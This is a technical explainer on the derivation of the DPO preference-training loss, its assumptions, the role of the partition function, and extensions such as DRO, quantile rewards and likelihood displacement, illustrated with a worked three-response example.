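# Assumptions behind preference-based training objectives in multi-turn and stochastic generation

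## Preference pairs, language models and sources of randomness

Preference-based training adjusts a language model using comparisons between outputs. A person, or another model acting as judge, picks the better of two outputs for the same prompt, and training raises the probability of that output relative to the other. For several years developers did this in two stages, first fitting a scoring model to the comparisons and then using reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) combined the two stages in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, DPO, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with a loss (the quantity that training minimises) of the kind used for ordinary classification.

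The loss used to train on preference pairs is derived from a statistical model of human choice and a decision problem in which the language model gives one response to one prompt. Developers now apply it to long conversations, agents that call tools, and models that reason at length before they answer, so it matters which parts of the derivation depend on the one-response setting.

### How a language model produces text

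A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; the models in *Ministral 3* (2026), a family of small models from the French company Mistral, have about 131,000. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the draw yields a special token that ends the response. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write in this way, with T for the number of tokens:

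π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, all earlier tokens)

The symbol π stands for the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the probability distribution from which the model draws its next token, response or action, given the text so far. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so the log-probability of the response is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

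Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a base model that may respond to a quiz question with another one, "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions in its training data usually appear in lists. Everything developers do after pretraining to get a usable assistant is called post-training. It normally begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good responses to instructions, and preference training comes later.

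### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w (w for "winning") and a rejected response y_l (l for "losing"). It contains no score, so a pair whose winner is only slightly more polite is recorded in the same way as a pair whose loser is dangerously wrong. Developers accept this loss of information because, as Rafailov and colleagues observe, relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

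In the classical procedure, people judge the responses, but today a model often does. In *Apertus 1.5*, the technical report of a Swiss public project, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) generated responses with 24 models and had a large language model rate each response from one to five on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. They averaged the four ratings and paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one. A "preference" in the resulting dataset of 245,898 pairs therefore means that the language model gave one response a higher average rating than the other.

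A dataset of this kind is offline, meaning that the responses exist before training starts, and other models may have written them. In online DPO, the model being trained generates new responses for each batch of prompts, and a judge ranks them immediately. Xu and colleagues applied each variant to the same fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, which initially scored 80.2 on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check. It scored 80.0 after training with offline pairs and 86.1 with online pairs. The two variants also used different judges and settings, so the origin of the responses may not explain the whole gap.

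### Two-stage RLHF, the reference model and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs a bridge from "this one beat that one" to a number that an optimiser can raise. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a score r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the two scores as follows:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

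Here σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference between them. People do not always choose this way, but most of the field uses the formula as a working assumption.

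In the first stage of two-stage RLHF, developers sample pairs of responses from the fine-tuned model, collect judgements and fit a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with an output layer that returns a single number. Fitting means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the pairs, which pushes the winner's score above the loser's. In the second stage they train the policy to maximise

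E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

where E denotes the average over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy. The reference model π_ref is the fixed starting model, typically the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the policy has moved from it: it is the average, over responses that the policy itself produces, of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away, and β times the divergence is the KL penalty.

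If the reference model gives a response a probability of 5% and the trained policy gives it 20%, the log-ratio is log 4, or about 1.39. At β = 0.1, this response incurs a penalty of about 0.14 points of reward. The increase in probability is worthwhile only if the response is good enough to offset that penalty.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on, so a policy that moves far from them may get high scores that don't reflect the quality of its responses. Without the penalty, a policy may also end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. Values of β are comparable only between losses of the same form. For example, Xu and colleagues used a β of 0.1 in their online stage and 25 in an offline stage whose loss adjusts for response length.

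The standard algorithm for the second stage has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Liu and colleagues note that PPO needs an additional model to estimate future reward. DPO starts from the same penalised objective and replaces the separate reward model with β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's.

### One decision or many

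Reinforcement learning can describe a chat in two ways. For example, a user writes that her train to Rome has been cancelled and asks what to do. One candidate response tells her to request a refund or board the next train, and another asks which company sold her the ticket.

Treated as a contextual bandit, this problem has one context, one action and one reward. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", and each possible action is called an arm. The user's message is the context, the complete response is the action and its score is the reward, after which the problem ends. This description includes neither the order of the words nor what the user writes next. The set of actions is enormous. With a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵¹ possible sequences of ten tokens.

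A Markov decision process (MDP) describes the same exchange as a series of steps. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) sets out the version in which each token is an action. The first state is the user's message. If the model samples the token "Which", the next state is her message followed by "Which", and each further token extends the text until the end token. Ordinary RLHF gives a reward only at this last step. The transitions are deterministic because the current text and the new token fully determine the next text.

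The same paper points out that two-stage RLHF mixes the bandit and MDP descriptions. The reward model rates whole responses, as in a bandit, while PPO optimises the policy token by token, as in an MDP. The original derivation of DPO uses the bandit description throughout.

A step can also be a complete message instead of a token. The question about the ticket then leads to a state that includes the user's response. She may name the company, ask why it matters, or close the window. The state and action no longer determine the next state, so the transition is stochastic. The full record of the interaction, including the model's messages and everything that comes back, is a trajectory.

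### Three sources of randomness

Writers on language models use "stochastic" for the model's own sampling, the replies of users and tools, and intermediate steps that nobody compares, although these three sources of randomness are treated differently in the mathematics.

Sampling is the most familiar source of randomness. Two runs on the same prompt can produce different responses, and a setting called temperature controls how widely they vary. *Ministral 3* reports a temperature of 0.7 for the two candidates in each online pair, and Xu and colleagues drew 12 responses per prompt at 1.0 for their smaller model. The one-step derivation already allows for this randomness, because its objective is an average over responses drawn from the policy and its solution is a probability distribution over responses. Dividing the response into tokens adds more draws from the policy but no other source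 of randomness. The prompt is random too, since users choose what to send, but both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

Replies from users and tools come from outside the policy. Write s_t for the state at step t, a_t for the action there and P for the probability of the next state. Once the first message is given, the probability of a trajectory is the product over all steps of

π(a_t | s_t) × P(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t)

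Training changes the policy π but does not directly change the transition probabilities P. When a single response is described token by token, every P equals 1, so the factor can be omitted. P can be less than 1 once a traveller answers a question or a timetable service reports which trains are running. An unhelpful message may then lead to a good outcome because the traveller was patient, or a sensible message to a bad one because the service was down. Comparing two complete trajectories therefore mixes the quality of the model's actions with this kind of luck.

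Hidden intermediate steps raise a different difficulty. Many current models write a reasoning trace, a stretch of working text, before the visible answer. For its reasoning models Mistral applies online DPO as a last stage, and *Ministral 3* notes that the developers strip the trace from each response before the reward model scores it. The resulting judgement concerns the answer alone. Yet the probability of the answer depends on every trace that could have led to it:

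p(y | x) = sum over all traces z of π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

Computing this sum is infeasible for traces that run to thousands of tokens. Diffusion models, which produce an image or a text by removing noise in many small random steps, have the same structure. A person comparing two finished images doesn't see the steps that led to either. As in ordinary sampling, the model itself draws these hidden steps, but the comparison covers only part of what the model drew, while the loss requires the probability of exactly what was compared.

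The Bradley-Terry model adds another source of randomness because it treats the judge's choice as probabilistic. This randomness affects which output in a pair is labeled as preferred, not how the two outputs were generated.

### Where developers use these methods now

Some recent open models combine direct preference methods with reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) places DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, and *Thomson* (2026) also uses DPO as a warm start for reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* applies DPO after reinforcement learning, for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The instruction-following models of *Ministral 3* go straight from fine-tuning to online DPO. Other models rely mainly on reinforcement learning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) justifies this choice on the grounds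 that a program can check every training task, while *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with a reward model for open-ended quality, which a program cannot check. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describe pipelines of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation from specialised teacher models, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls this type of recipe standard.

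Developers of the most capable proprietary models seldom publish comparable detail, so this account covers the open part of the field. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert says that DPO and its variants perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, and that they remain in use because they are simple.

Several of these projects already go beyond a single prompt and a single response. *Olmo 3* includes multi-turn conversations in its preference data. The second DPO stage in *Thomson* uses pairs from decision points in the middle of a research agent's work, with the earlier steps as shared context, and Mistral lets its models run tools while they generate the responses to be ranked. In each case, the loss comes from a derivation for one response to one prompt. What assumptions are needed to extend it to conversations, tool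 use and hidden reasoning?

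## How the single-turn objective is derived

Some of the assumptions that Rafailov and colleagues need to get from the objective of two-stage RLHF to the DPO loss are explicit in their paper, and others come with the setting of one prompt and one response. There are seven:

1. One shared prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt x.
2. One action. The model gives one complete response, and the problem then ends.
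3. A score that depends only on prompt and response. A fixed number r(x, y) measures how good response y is. It doesn't vary with the judge, with the other response in the pair or with anything that happens later.
4. A positive reference probability. The reference model gives every relevant response a probability above zero, however small, and β is also above zero.
5. A sufficient policy class. The model in training can represent the optimal policy for every prompt.
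6. Logistic choices. Judges choose between two responses with the probabilities of the Bradley-Terry model.
7. Enough comparisons. The dataset covers the relevant responses, and it is large enough for the frequency of each choice to match its probability.

### The policy that maximises the penalised reward

For a single prompt, the expected reward and the KL penalty fit into one sum over all possible responses y:

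J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) · [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

This line treats a whole response as one action with one score (assumptions 2 and 3). It also requires a positive reference probability (assumption 4). If π_ref gave some response a probability of zero, any policy that gave it a positive probability would incur an infinite penalty that no score could offset.

RLHF averages J over many prompts. If the policy's distribution can be set separately for each prompt, maximising J for each one also maximises the average. Rafailov and colleagues allow this by optimising over all possible distributions, not just those a particular neural network can produce. Assumption 5 later removes the difference between these two sets.

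The next step moves the reward inside the logarithm. Because r equals β log exp(r/β), the objective becomes

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The sum now resembles a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator do not add up to 1. Their total is the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing each term by this total gives a proper probability distribution:

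π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π*, the objective is

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π*(· | x))

Only the divergence depends on π. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. This follows because log u is at most u − 1, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = π*/π and averaging over π gives −KL ≤ Σ_y (π* − π), where the sum runs over the responses that π can produce and is at most 1 − 1 = 0. The maximiser of J is therefore π*, and the maximum is β log Z(x). In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) call this maximum the optimal value of the prompt and obtain Z by dividing it by β and exponentiating.

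The formula for π* starts from the reference model's probabilities, raising those of high-scoring responses and lowering those of low-scoring ones. For two responses to the same prompt, the ratio of their probabilities under π* is their ratio under π_ref multiplied by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). A one-point lead in score multiplies the ratio by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Suppose the model can give only three responses to the traveller whose train to Rome was cancelled: the advice about a refund or the next train, the question about her ticket, and a plain expression of sympathy. Let β = 1.

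| Response | π_ref | r | π_ref · exp(r) | π* | log(π*/π_ref) | log-ratio + log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.360 | −0.329 | 1 |
| 2. Question | 0.3 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.587 | 0.671 | 2 |
| 3. Sympathy | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.053 | −1.329 | 0 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 3.776, whose logarithm is 1.329. Under π*, the expected reward is 1.534 and the penalty is 0.205, which leaves 1.329, exactly log Z. The unchanged reference model has an expected reward of 1.1 and no penalty. A policy that always produced the question would have a reward of 2 but a penalty of 1.204, leaving 0.796. The best policy, π*, produces the question most often but still gives the advice more than a third of the time.

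### Recovering the score and cancelling the partition function

In two-stage RLHF, developers know the fitted reward and look for the policy. DPO uses the same formula in the opposite direction. Taking the logarithm of both sides of the equation for π* and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last two columns of the table show this calculation. Adding 1.329 to the log-ratios −0.329, 0.671 and −1.329 returns the original scores of 1, 2 and 0. This step again relies on Assumption 4, because the log-ratio is undefined for a response to which both models give zero probability.

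For a real language model the equation is still of little use, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write. Even an estimate of it is expensive, as Rafailov and colleagues point out. They get around the problem by substituting the equation into the Bradley-Terry model (assumption 6), in which only the difference between two scores counts:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

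= σ(β log(π*(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) + β log Z(x) − β log(π*(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)) − β log Z(x))

= σ(β log(π*(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π*(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)))

The term β log Z(x) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt (assumption 1). For responses to two different prompts x₁ and x₂, the expression would retain β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂), which is intractable to compute. The cancellation also means that comparisons provide no information about any part of the score that all responses to a prompt share.

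In the example, the log-ratio is 0.671 for the question and −0.329 for the advice. These differ by 1, as do their scores, so a judge prefers the question with probability σ(1) = 0.731. The calculation uses only the probabilities under π* and π_ref.

Rafailov and colleagues extend the result to rankings of more than two responses through the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best response, then repeatedly picks the best of those that remain, each time with probability proportional to exp(r). Every exp(r) contains the same factor involving Z(x), which cancels from the probability of each choice. With two responses, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

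### The loss

So far, the equations describe an optimal policy that nobody has. The last step replaces π* with the model in training, π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters. Its implicit reward is

r̂(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method for fitting such a model, selects the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice, this means minimising the average negative logarithm of their probabilities:

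L_DPO = −E[log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l))]

The average runs over the preference pairs in the dataset. The loss is the same one that two-stage RLHF uses to fit its reward model, except that the implicit reward replaces the reward model's output. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO as a classification problem in which the policy's log-probabilities act as the reward.

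Each pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each response under each model. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its two log-probabilities once, before training starts. According to Lambert, this cuts peak memory use by 50%.

The original objective averages over responses drawn from the policy, but the loss averages over responses already in the dataset. This change is valid because the equation for the preference probability holds for every pair of responses, regardless of their source. In theory, then, DPO does not need responses from the model being trained. It does need a suitable reference model, and Rafailov and colleagues use the fine-tuned model that generated the pairs when it is available. When it is not, they fine-tune another model on the preferred responses so that the responses in the dataset are not too unusual for it.

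### The gradient

The gradient of the loss shows how each pair changes the model. The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u), and here u is the difference between the two implicit rewards. The reference model's probabilities are constants, so they have no gradient of their own. The result is

∇L_DPO = −β · E[σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · (∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x))]

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, so the expression in the last pair of brackets increases the log-probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. The factor σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) sets the pair's weight. When training starts from the reference model, both implicit rewards are zero and the factor is 0.5 for every pair. It approaches 1 if the model firmly ranks the pair in the wrong order and 0 if it firmly ranks the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues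 found that a simpler version without this weighting could make a language model degenerate.

The example also shows where training stops. Suppose judges compare the question with the advice many times and choose the question in 73.1% of cases. At π*, each comparison won by the question has a weight of σ(−1) = 0.269, while each one won by the advice has a weight of 0.731. The total push in one direction is 0.731 × 0.269, and the total push in the other is 0.269 × 0.731, so they cancel. More generally, if judges prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p, the average push towards y₁ is proportional to

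p − σ(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂))

This is the actual frequency of the choice minus the model's predicted frequency. At the start of training it is 0.731 − 0.5 = 0.231, and it shrinks to zero as the prediction improves. The average loss for this pair falls from 0.693 to 0.582 but no further, because more than a quarter of the choices go the other way and even the correct policy cannot predict which ones.

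### What counts as enough comparisons

This balance depends on the dataset containing choices in both directions, but many preference datasets contain each pair only once. Even if three judges compared the question with the advice, there would be a 39% chance of all three choosing the question. No comparison would then favor the advice, and the loss would keep falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grew. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that in such a case the loss reaches its lowest value only when the rejected response has a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty in the original objective then no longer restrains the policy. In practice developers stop training long before this point, but that restraint comes from the training procedure, not the objective.

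The dataset must also cover the relevant responses. Suppose judges compare the question and the advice thousands of times but never see the expression of sympathy. The loss then depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities. The policy (0.152, 0.248, 0.600) has the same ratio as π* and therefore the same loss, although it gives most of its probability to the worst response. It also makes both of the compared responses less probable than the reference model does. Lambert describes the same pattern in real DPO training, where the probabilities of both responses in a pair can fall as long as the rejected response's probability falls further.

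Richemond and colleagues prove a related result for a loss that uses numerical scores of single responses instead of pairs. This loss has a unique optimum if the data and the reference model cover the same set of responses. With pairs, the comparisons must also link the responses to one another. Comparing the question with the advice and the advice with the sympathy would be enough, since those two differences determine the difference between the question and the sympathy.

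### When DPO and two-stage RLHF are equivalent

Suppose all seven assumptions hold, both methods use the same reference model and β, the reward model in two-stage RLHF can represent the true score, and every optimisation reaches its optimum. The two methods then produce the same policy, so both assign the same probability to any given response to a prompt.

For two-stage RLHF, this follows from the first half of the derivation. The reward model learns the correct score differences, and the policy that maximises the penalised reward is π*. For DPO, the loss is lowest when the predicted preference probability is correct for every pair. Differences between implicit rewards then equal differences between true scores, so π_θ must be proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Since probabilities add up to 1, π_θ must equal π*. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods have identical optimal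 policies when the Bradley-Terry model holds. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that both methods attain the highest possible value of the penalised objective if the reward class contains the true score and the policy class contains π*.

The two methods can agree even when both are wrong. Swamy and colleagues show that they give the same policy on any finite dataset, provided that the reward model can represent exactly the same scores as the policy's log-probabilities and the policy class contains the optimum. Suppose judges compare the question with the advice only ten times and choose the question six times. Both methods then estimate a score difference of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, instead of the correct value of 1, and make the question 0.9 times as probable as the advice instead of 1.63 times.

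*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) extends this agreement between DPO and two-stage RLHF to judges with different preferences. A single Bradley-Terry score may describe these judges' combined choices badly, but each fitted score still corresponds to exactly one DPO policy, and two-stage RLHF with the same β reaches that policy. The two methods therefore agree even if choices aren't logistic, but the policy they reach is optimal for a true score only if choices are logistic.

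Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only under a further condition, that π* gives the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. The condition can fail when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response or when β is large. In the example, raising β to 3 changes π* to (0.471, 0.394, 0.135), which makes the advice more probable than the question, although judges still prefer the question 73.1% of the time.

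The equivalence between DPO and two-stage RLHF still holds in this case. The log-ratios are 0.273 for the question and −0.060 for the advice. Their difference, multiplied by 3, is again 1, so the formula still gives a preference probability of 0.731. Yang and colleagues' own equation for the log-probability difference under π* holds whether that difference is positive or negative. With enough comparisons, DPO therefore approaches the same policy as two-stage RLHF, including the higher probability for the advice. Yang and colleagues' condition is about whether this policy ranks responses as people do. The KL penalty does not guarantee that, and they propose adding explicit constraints to the objective to enforce it.

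Two algorithms with the same optimum can differ in how close they get to it. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with film reviews, using a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and formed six pairs per opening, with the more positive continuation as the winner. At every level of KL divergence, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's score. No policy can do better than the optimum of the penalised objective, so PPO must not have reached it.

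Lambert reports other comparisons that favour the two-stage method, as do Swamy and colleagues. Shi and colleagues give one possible reason, which applies even when both model classes are expressive enough. They construct a task in which the true score depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model restricted to k features can reduce the error to roughly k log d / n. For d = 1,000 and k = 5, these rates are 1,000/n and about 35/n, ignoring constants. This gap disappears as n grows, but when the policy class is too limited to contain π*, a gap between the two methods may remain even with unlimited data.

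## What the partition function does and what its cancellation leaves open

DPO is practical because the partition function Z(x) cancels out of its loss. However, Z(x) measures how good the available responses to a prompt are, and without it the loss does not determine the absolute probabilities of the compared responses.

### An average over the reference model's responses

Each term of Z(x) is exp(r(x, y)/β) multiplied by the probability of y under the reference model. The sum is therefore an average over the responses that the reference model would give:

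Z(x) = E[exp(r(x, y)/β)], with y drawn from π_ref(· | x)

In the traveller's example, the average over the three responses is 3.776 at β = 1.

A real model has no such short list. With a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens, there are more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences of 500 tokens. The usual way to estimate a sum this large is to average a few thousand samples, but here the exponential gives most of the weight to rare responses with very high scores. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, analyse the case in which rewards follow a standard normal distribution under the reference model and β is 0.1, an ordinary setting. The rewards that contribute most to the average then lie about ten standard deviations above the mean, where roughly one draw in 10²³ lands. The correct value of β log Z(x) is 5, but a thousand draws would typically give an estimate of about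 2.6. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate needs about 10⁴⁰ samples. That number is only an illustration, because real rewards won't follow a normal distribution that far out.

### The value of a prompt

The maximum of the penalised objective, β log Z(x), is the value of the prompt, V(x). For the traveller it is 1.329, which lies between the reference model's average score of 1.1 and the best response's score of 2. Where it falls in that range depends on β. At β = 10 the value is 1.12, because the penalty is large enough to keep the best policy close to the reference model. At β = 0.1 it is 1.88. Reinforcement learning researchers call this quantity a soft value because it behaves like a smoothed maximum.

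With this notation, the equation that links the score to the optimal policy becomes

r(x, y) − V(x) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

A response becomes more probable than it was under the reference model only if its score exceeds the prompt's value. The advice has a score of 1, close to the reference model's average, but its probability still falls from 0.5 to 0.360 because the prompt's value is 1.329.

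V(x) also matters for PPO. Rafailov and colleagues point out that subtracting it from the reward doesn't change the optimum, but that without it the gradient can vary so much between samples that learning becomes unstable. Developers have therefore trained a separate value model or subtracted the score of a human-written response as a rough substitute, neither of which DPO needs.

### Adding a constant to every score for a prompt

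Let f(x) be any function of the prompt alone, and replace r(x, y) with r(x, y) + f(x). This multiplies every term of Z(x), and therefore Z(x) itself, by exp(f(x)/β), so the value rises by f(x). The factor cancels between the numerator and denominator of the formula for π*, leaving π* unchanged. The judges' choices do not change either, since they depend only on score differences. Rafailov and colleagues group all rewards that differ in this way into one class and prove that every reward in a class leads to the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

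If the scores of the traveller's three responses were each 10 lower, at −9, −8 and −10 instead of 1, 2 and 0, Z would fall from 3.776 to about 0.00017 and the value from 1.329 to −8.671. The optimal policy would still be (0.360, 0.587, 0.053), and judges would still prefer the question to the advice 73.1% of the time. We therefore can't tell from comparisons alone whether a judge picked the better of two excellent answers or the less harmful of two dangerous ones.

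From each class, DPO selects the reward for which Z(x) equals 1. In the example, these implicit rewards are −0.329, 0.671 and −1.329, whichever set of scores produced the comparisons. A positive implicit reward means only that training has made a response more probable, so a response with 0.671 on one prompt may be far worse than a response with −0.329 on another. Losing this information doesn't harm the policy when the model gives a single response, because the model doesn't choose its prompts and only has to divide its probability among the responses to the prompt it gets. In a longer interaction, its actions affect which state comes next, so the values of different states matter.

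### Learning from one response at a time

Most users see only one answer and may rate it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Richemond and colleagues argue that such feedback is far more abundant than preference pairs. Each example in this kind of dataset consists of a prompt, a single response and a score. Without a second response to the same prompt, V(x) does not cancel, so the training procedure has to estimate it.

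Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), trains a policy π and a value function V together by minimising

L(π, V) = ½ · E[(r(x, y) − V(x) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)))²]

The average is over the scored responses in the dataset. When π is π* and V is the true value, the equation for r(x, y) − V(x) holds exactly, so the expression inside the square is zero for every response.

The target log-ratio for a response is its score minus V(x), so V(x) determines whether training makes the response more or less probable. With the correct value of 1.329, the question's score of 2 gives a target of 0.671, and training makes the question more probable. If V(x) were stuck at 2.5, the target would be −0.5, and training would make the question less probable even though it is the best response. When all three responses have scores, the loss can reveal this error, because at V(x) = 2.5 the three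 target probabilities add up to only 0.31 rather than 1, and no policy can meet them all. This constraint is why the optimum is unique when the data cover the same responses as the reference model.

In ordinary policy-gradient methods, a value function only reduces noise, because the responses come from the current policy and subtracting any function of the prompt leaves the average gradient unchanged. DRO uses responses from another policy, and Richemond and colleagues show that in this case removing V(x) or using the wrong function biases the update. Their bound on the resulting error in the policy's log-probabilities contains the factor 2/β, so the same mistake in V(x) can cause a larger error when β is small.

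Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of scored responses, with two T5 language models. They compared it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also learns from single responses but, by their description, assumes the same Z for every prompt in a batch. A language model judged the outputs and preferred DRO's in 63.4% of cases for the 770-million-parameter model and 57.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model. In a separate test with shorter training, replacing prompt-specific values with a single value per batch cut DRO's win rate against the fine-tuned starting model from 76.6% to 72.1%. Prompts seem to differ in value enough to matter, though they call their study limited in tasks and scale.

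Matrenok and colleagues avoid learning V(x) by changing the reward. They replace a response's score with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If the scores are continuous, these quantiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for every prompt, and Z has an exact formula:

Z = β · (exp(1/β) − 1)

At β = 0.1, V is 0.77 for every prompt. A response that beats 95% of the reference model's responses should become about six times as probable, while a median response should fall to about 7% of its former probability. Estimating the quantiles requires extra responses from the reference model, between one and 20 per prompt in the experiments. On programming problems, a model with 8 billion parameters passed 32.7% of test cases after this training and 30.2% after DPO. Chat results ranged from a clear lead over DPO to a tie, depending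 on the model and dataset. The quantile still only ranks a response against the reference model's other responses, so V is the same for a prompt on which every response is bad as for one on which every response is good.

### What a pairwise loss leaves free

If judges compare only the advice and the question, the loss does not determine the probability of the sympathy. The table shows how much worse a policy can do on the original objective as a result when β = 1.

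| Policy | Advice | Question | Sympathy | DPO loss | Expected reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.693 | 1.100 |
| Optimal policy π* | 0.360 | 0.587 | 0.053 | 0.582 | 1.329 |
| Displaced policy | 0.038 | 0.062 | 0.900 | 0.582 | −0.996 |

The displaced policy has nearly the same loss as the optimum, but under the original objective it is worse than no training.

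The freedom comes from the cancelled term. Any policy that fits the comparisons gives the advice and the question the probabilities π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − c)/β) for some constant c. At the optimum c is V(x), or 1.329, while for the displaced policy it is 3.577. The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so c cancels just as V(x) did. The probabilities must still add up to 1, but any probability the two responses lose can go to the uncompared response. Adding the same amount to both log-probabilities therefore leaves the loss unchanged, which Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*.

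Training may not lead to such a policy even if the loss permits it. If each of the three responses had its own adjustable logit (the number that the softmax function converts into a probability), gradient descent from the reference model would end at about (0.304, 0.496, 0.200). The question would gain probability, the advice would lose it, and the probability of the sympathy would not change. In a language model, however, every update changes parameters that many responses share, which can move probability to text that nobody compared.

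### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the preference loss falls. The displacement is benign if the lost probability goes to responses that are about as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

The paper's explanation starts with how a model chooses a token. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and has a similar list, the unembedding, for every token in its vocabulary. A token's logit is the inner product of the hidden embedding and that token's unembedding. Training on a pair of single-token responses moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This also raises the logits of other tokens whose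 unembeddings point in that direction.

A made-up example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each token has one number that measures denial, with 1.5 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". If the judge prefers "No" to "Never", the update direction is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, away from denial. A small step changes the logits in proportion to −0.75 for "Never", −0.5 for "No" and +0.5 for "Yes". The loss falls because the logit for "No" rises relative to "Never", but the logit for "Yes" rises relative to both.

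Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens for prompts that ask whether it agrees with a statement, then applied DPO to a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" gained. Other cases were harmless. Training the same model to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability went to variants such as "yes". These runs had neither long responses nor conflicts between training examples, so neither is necessary for the effect.

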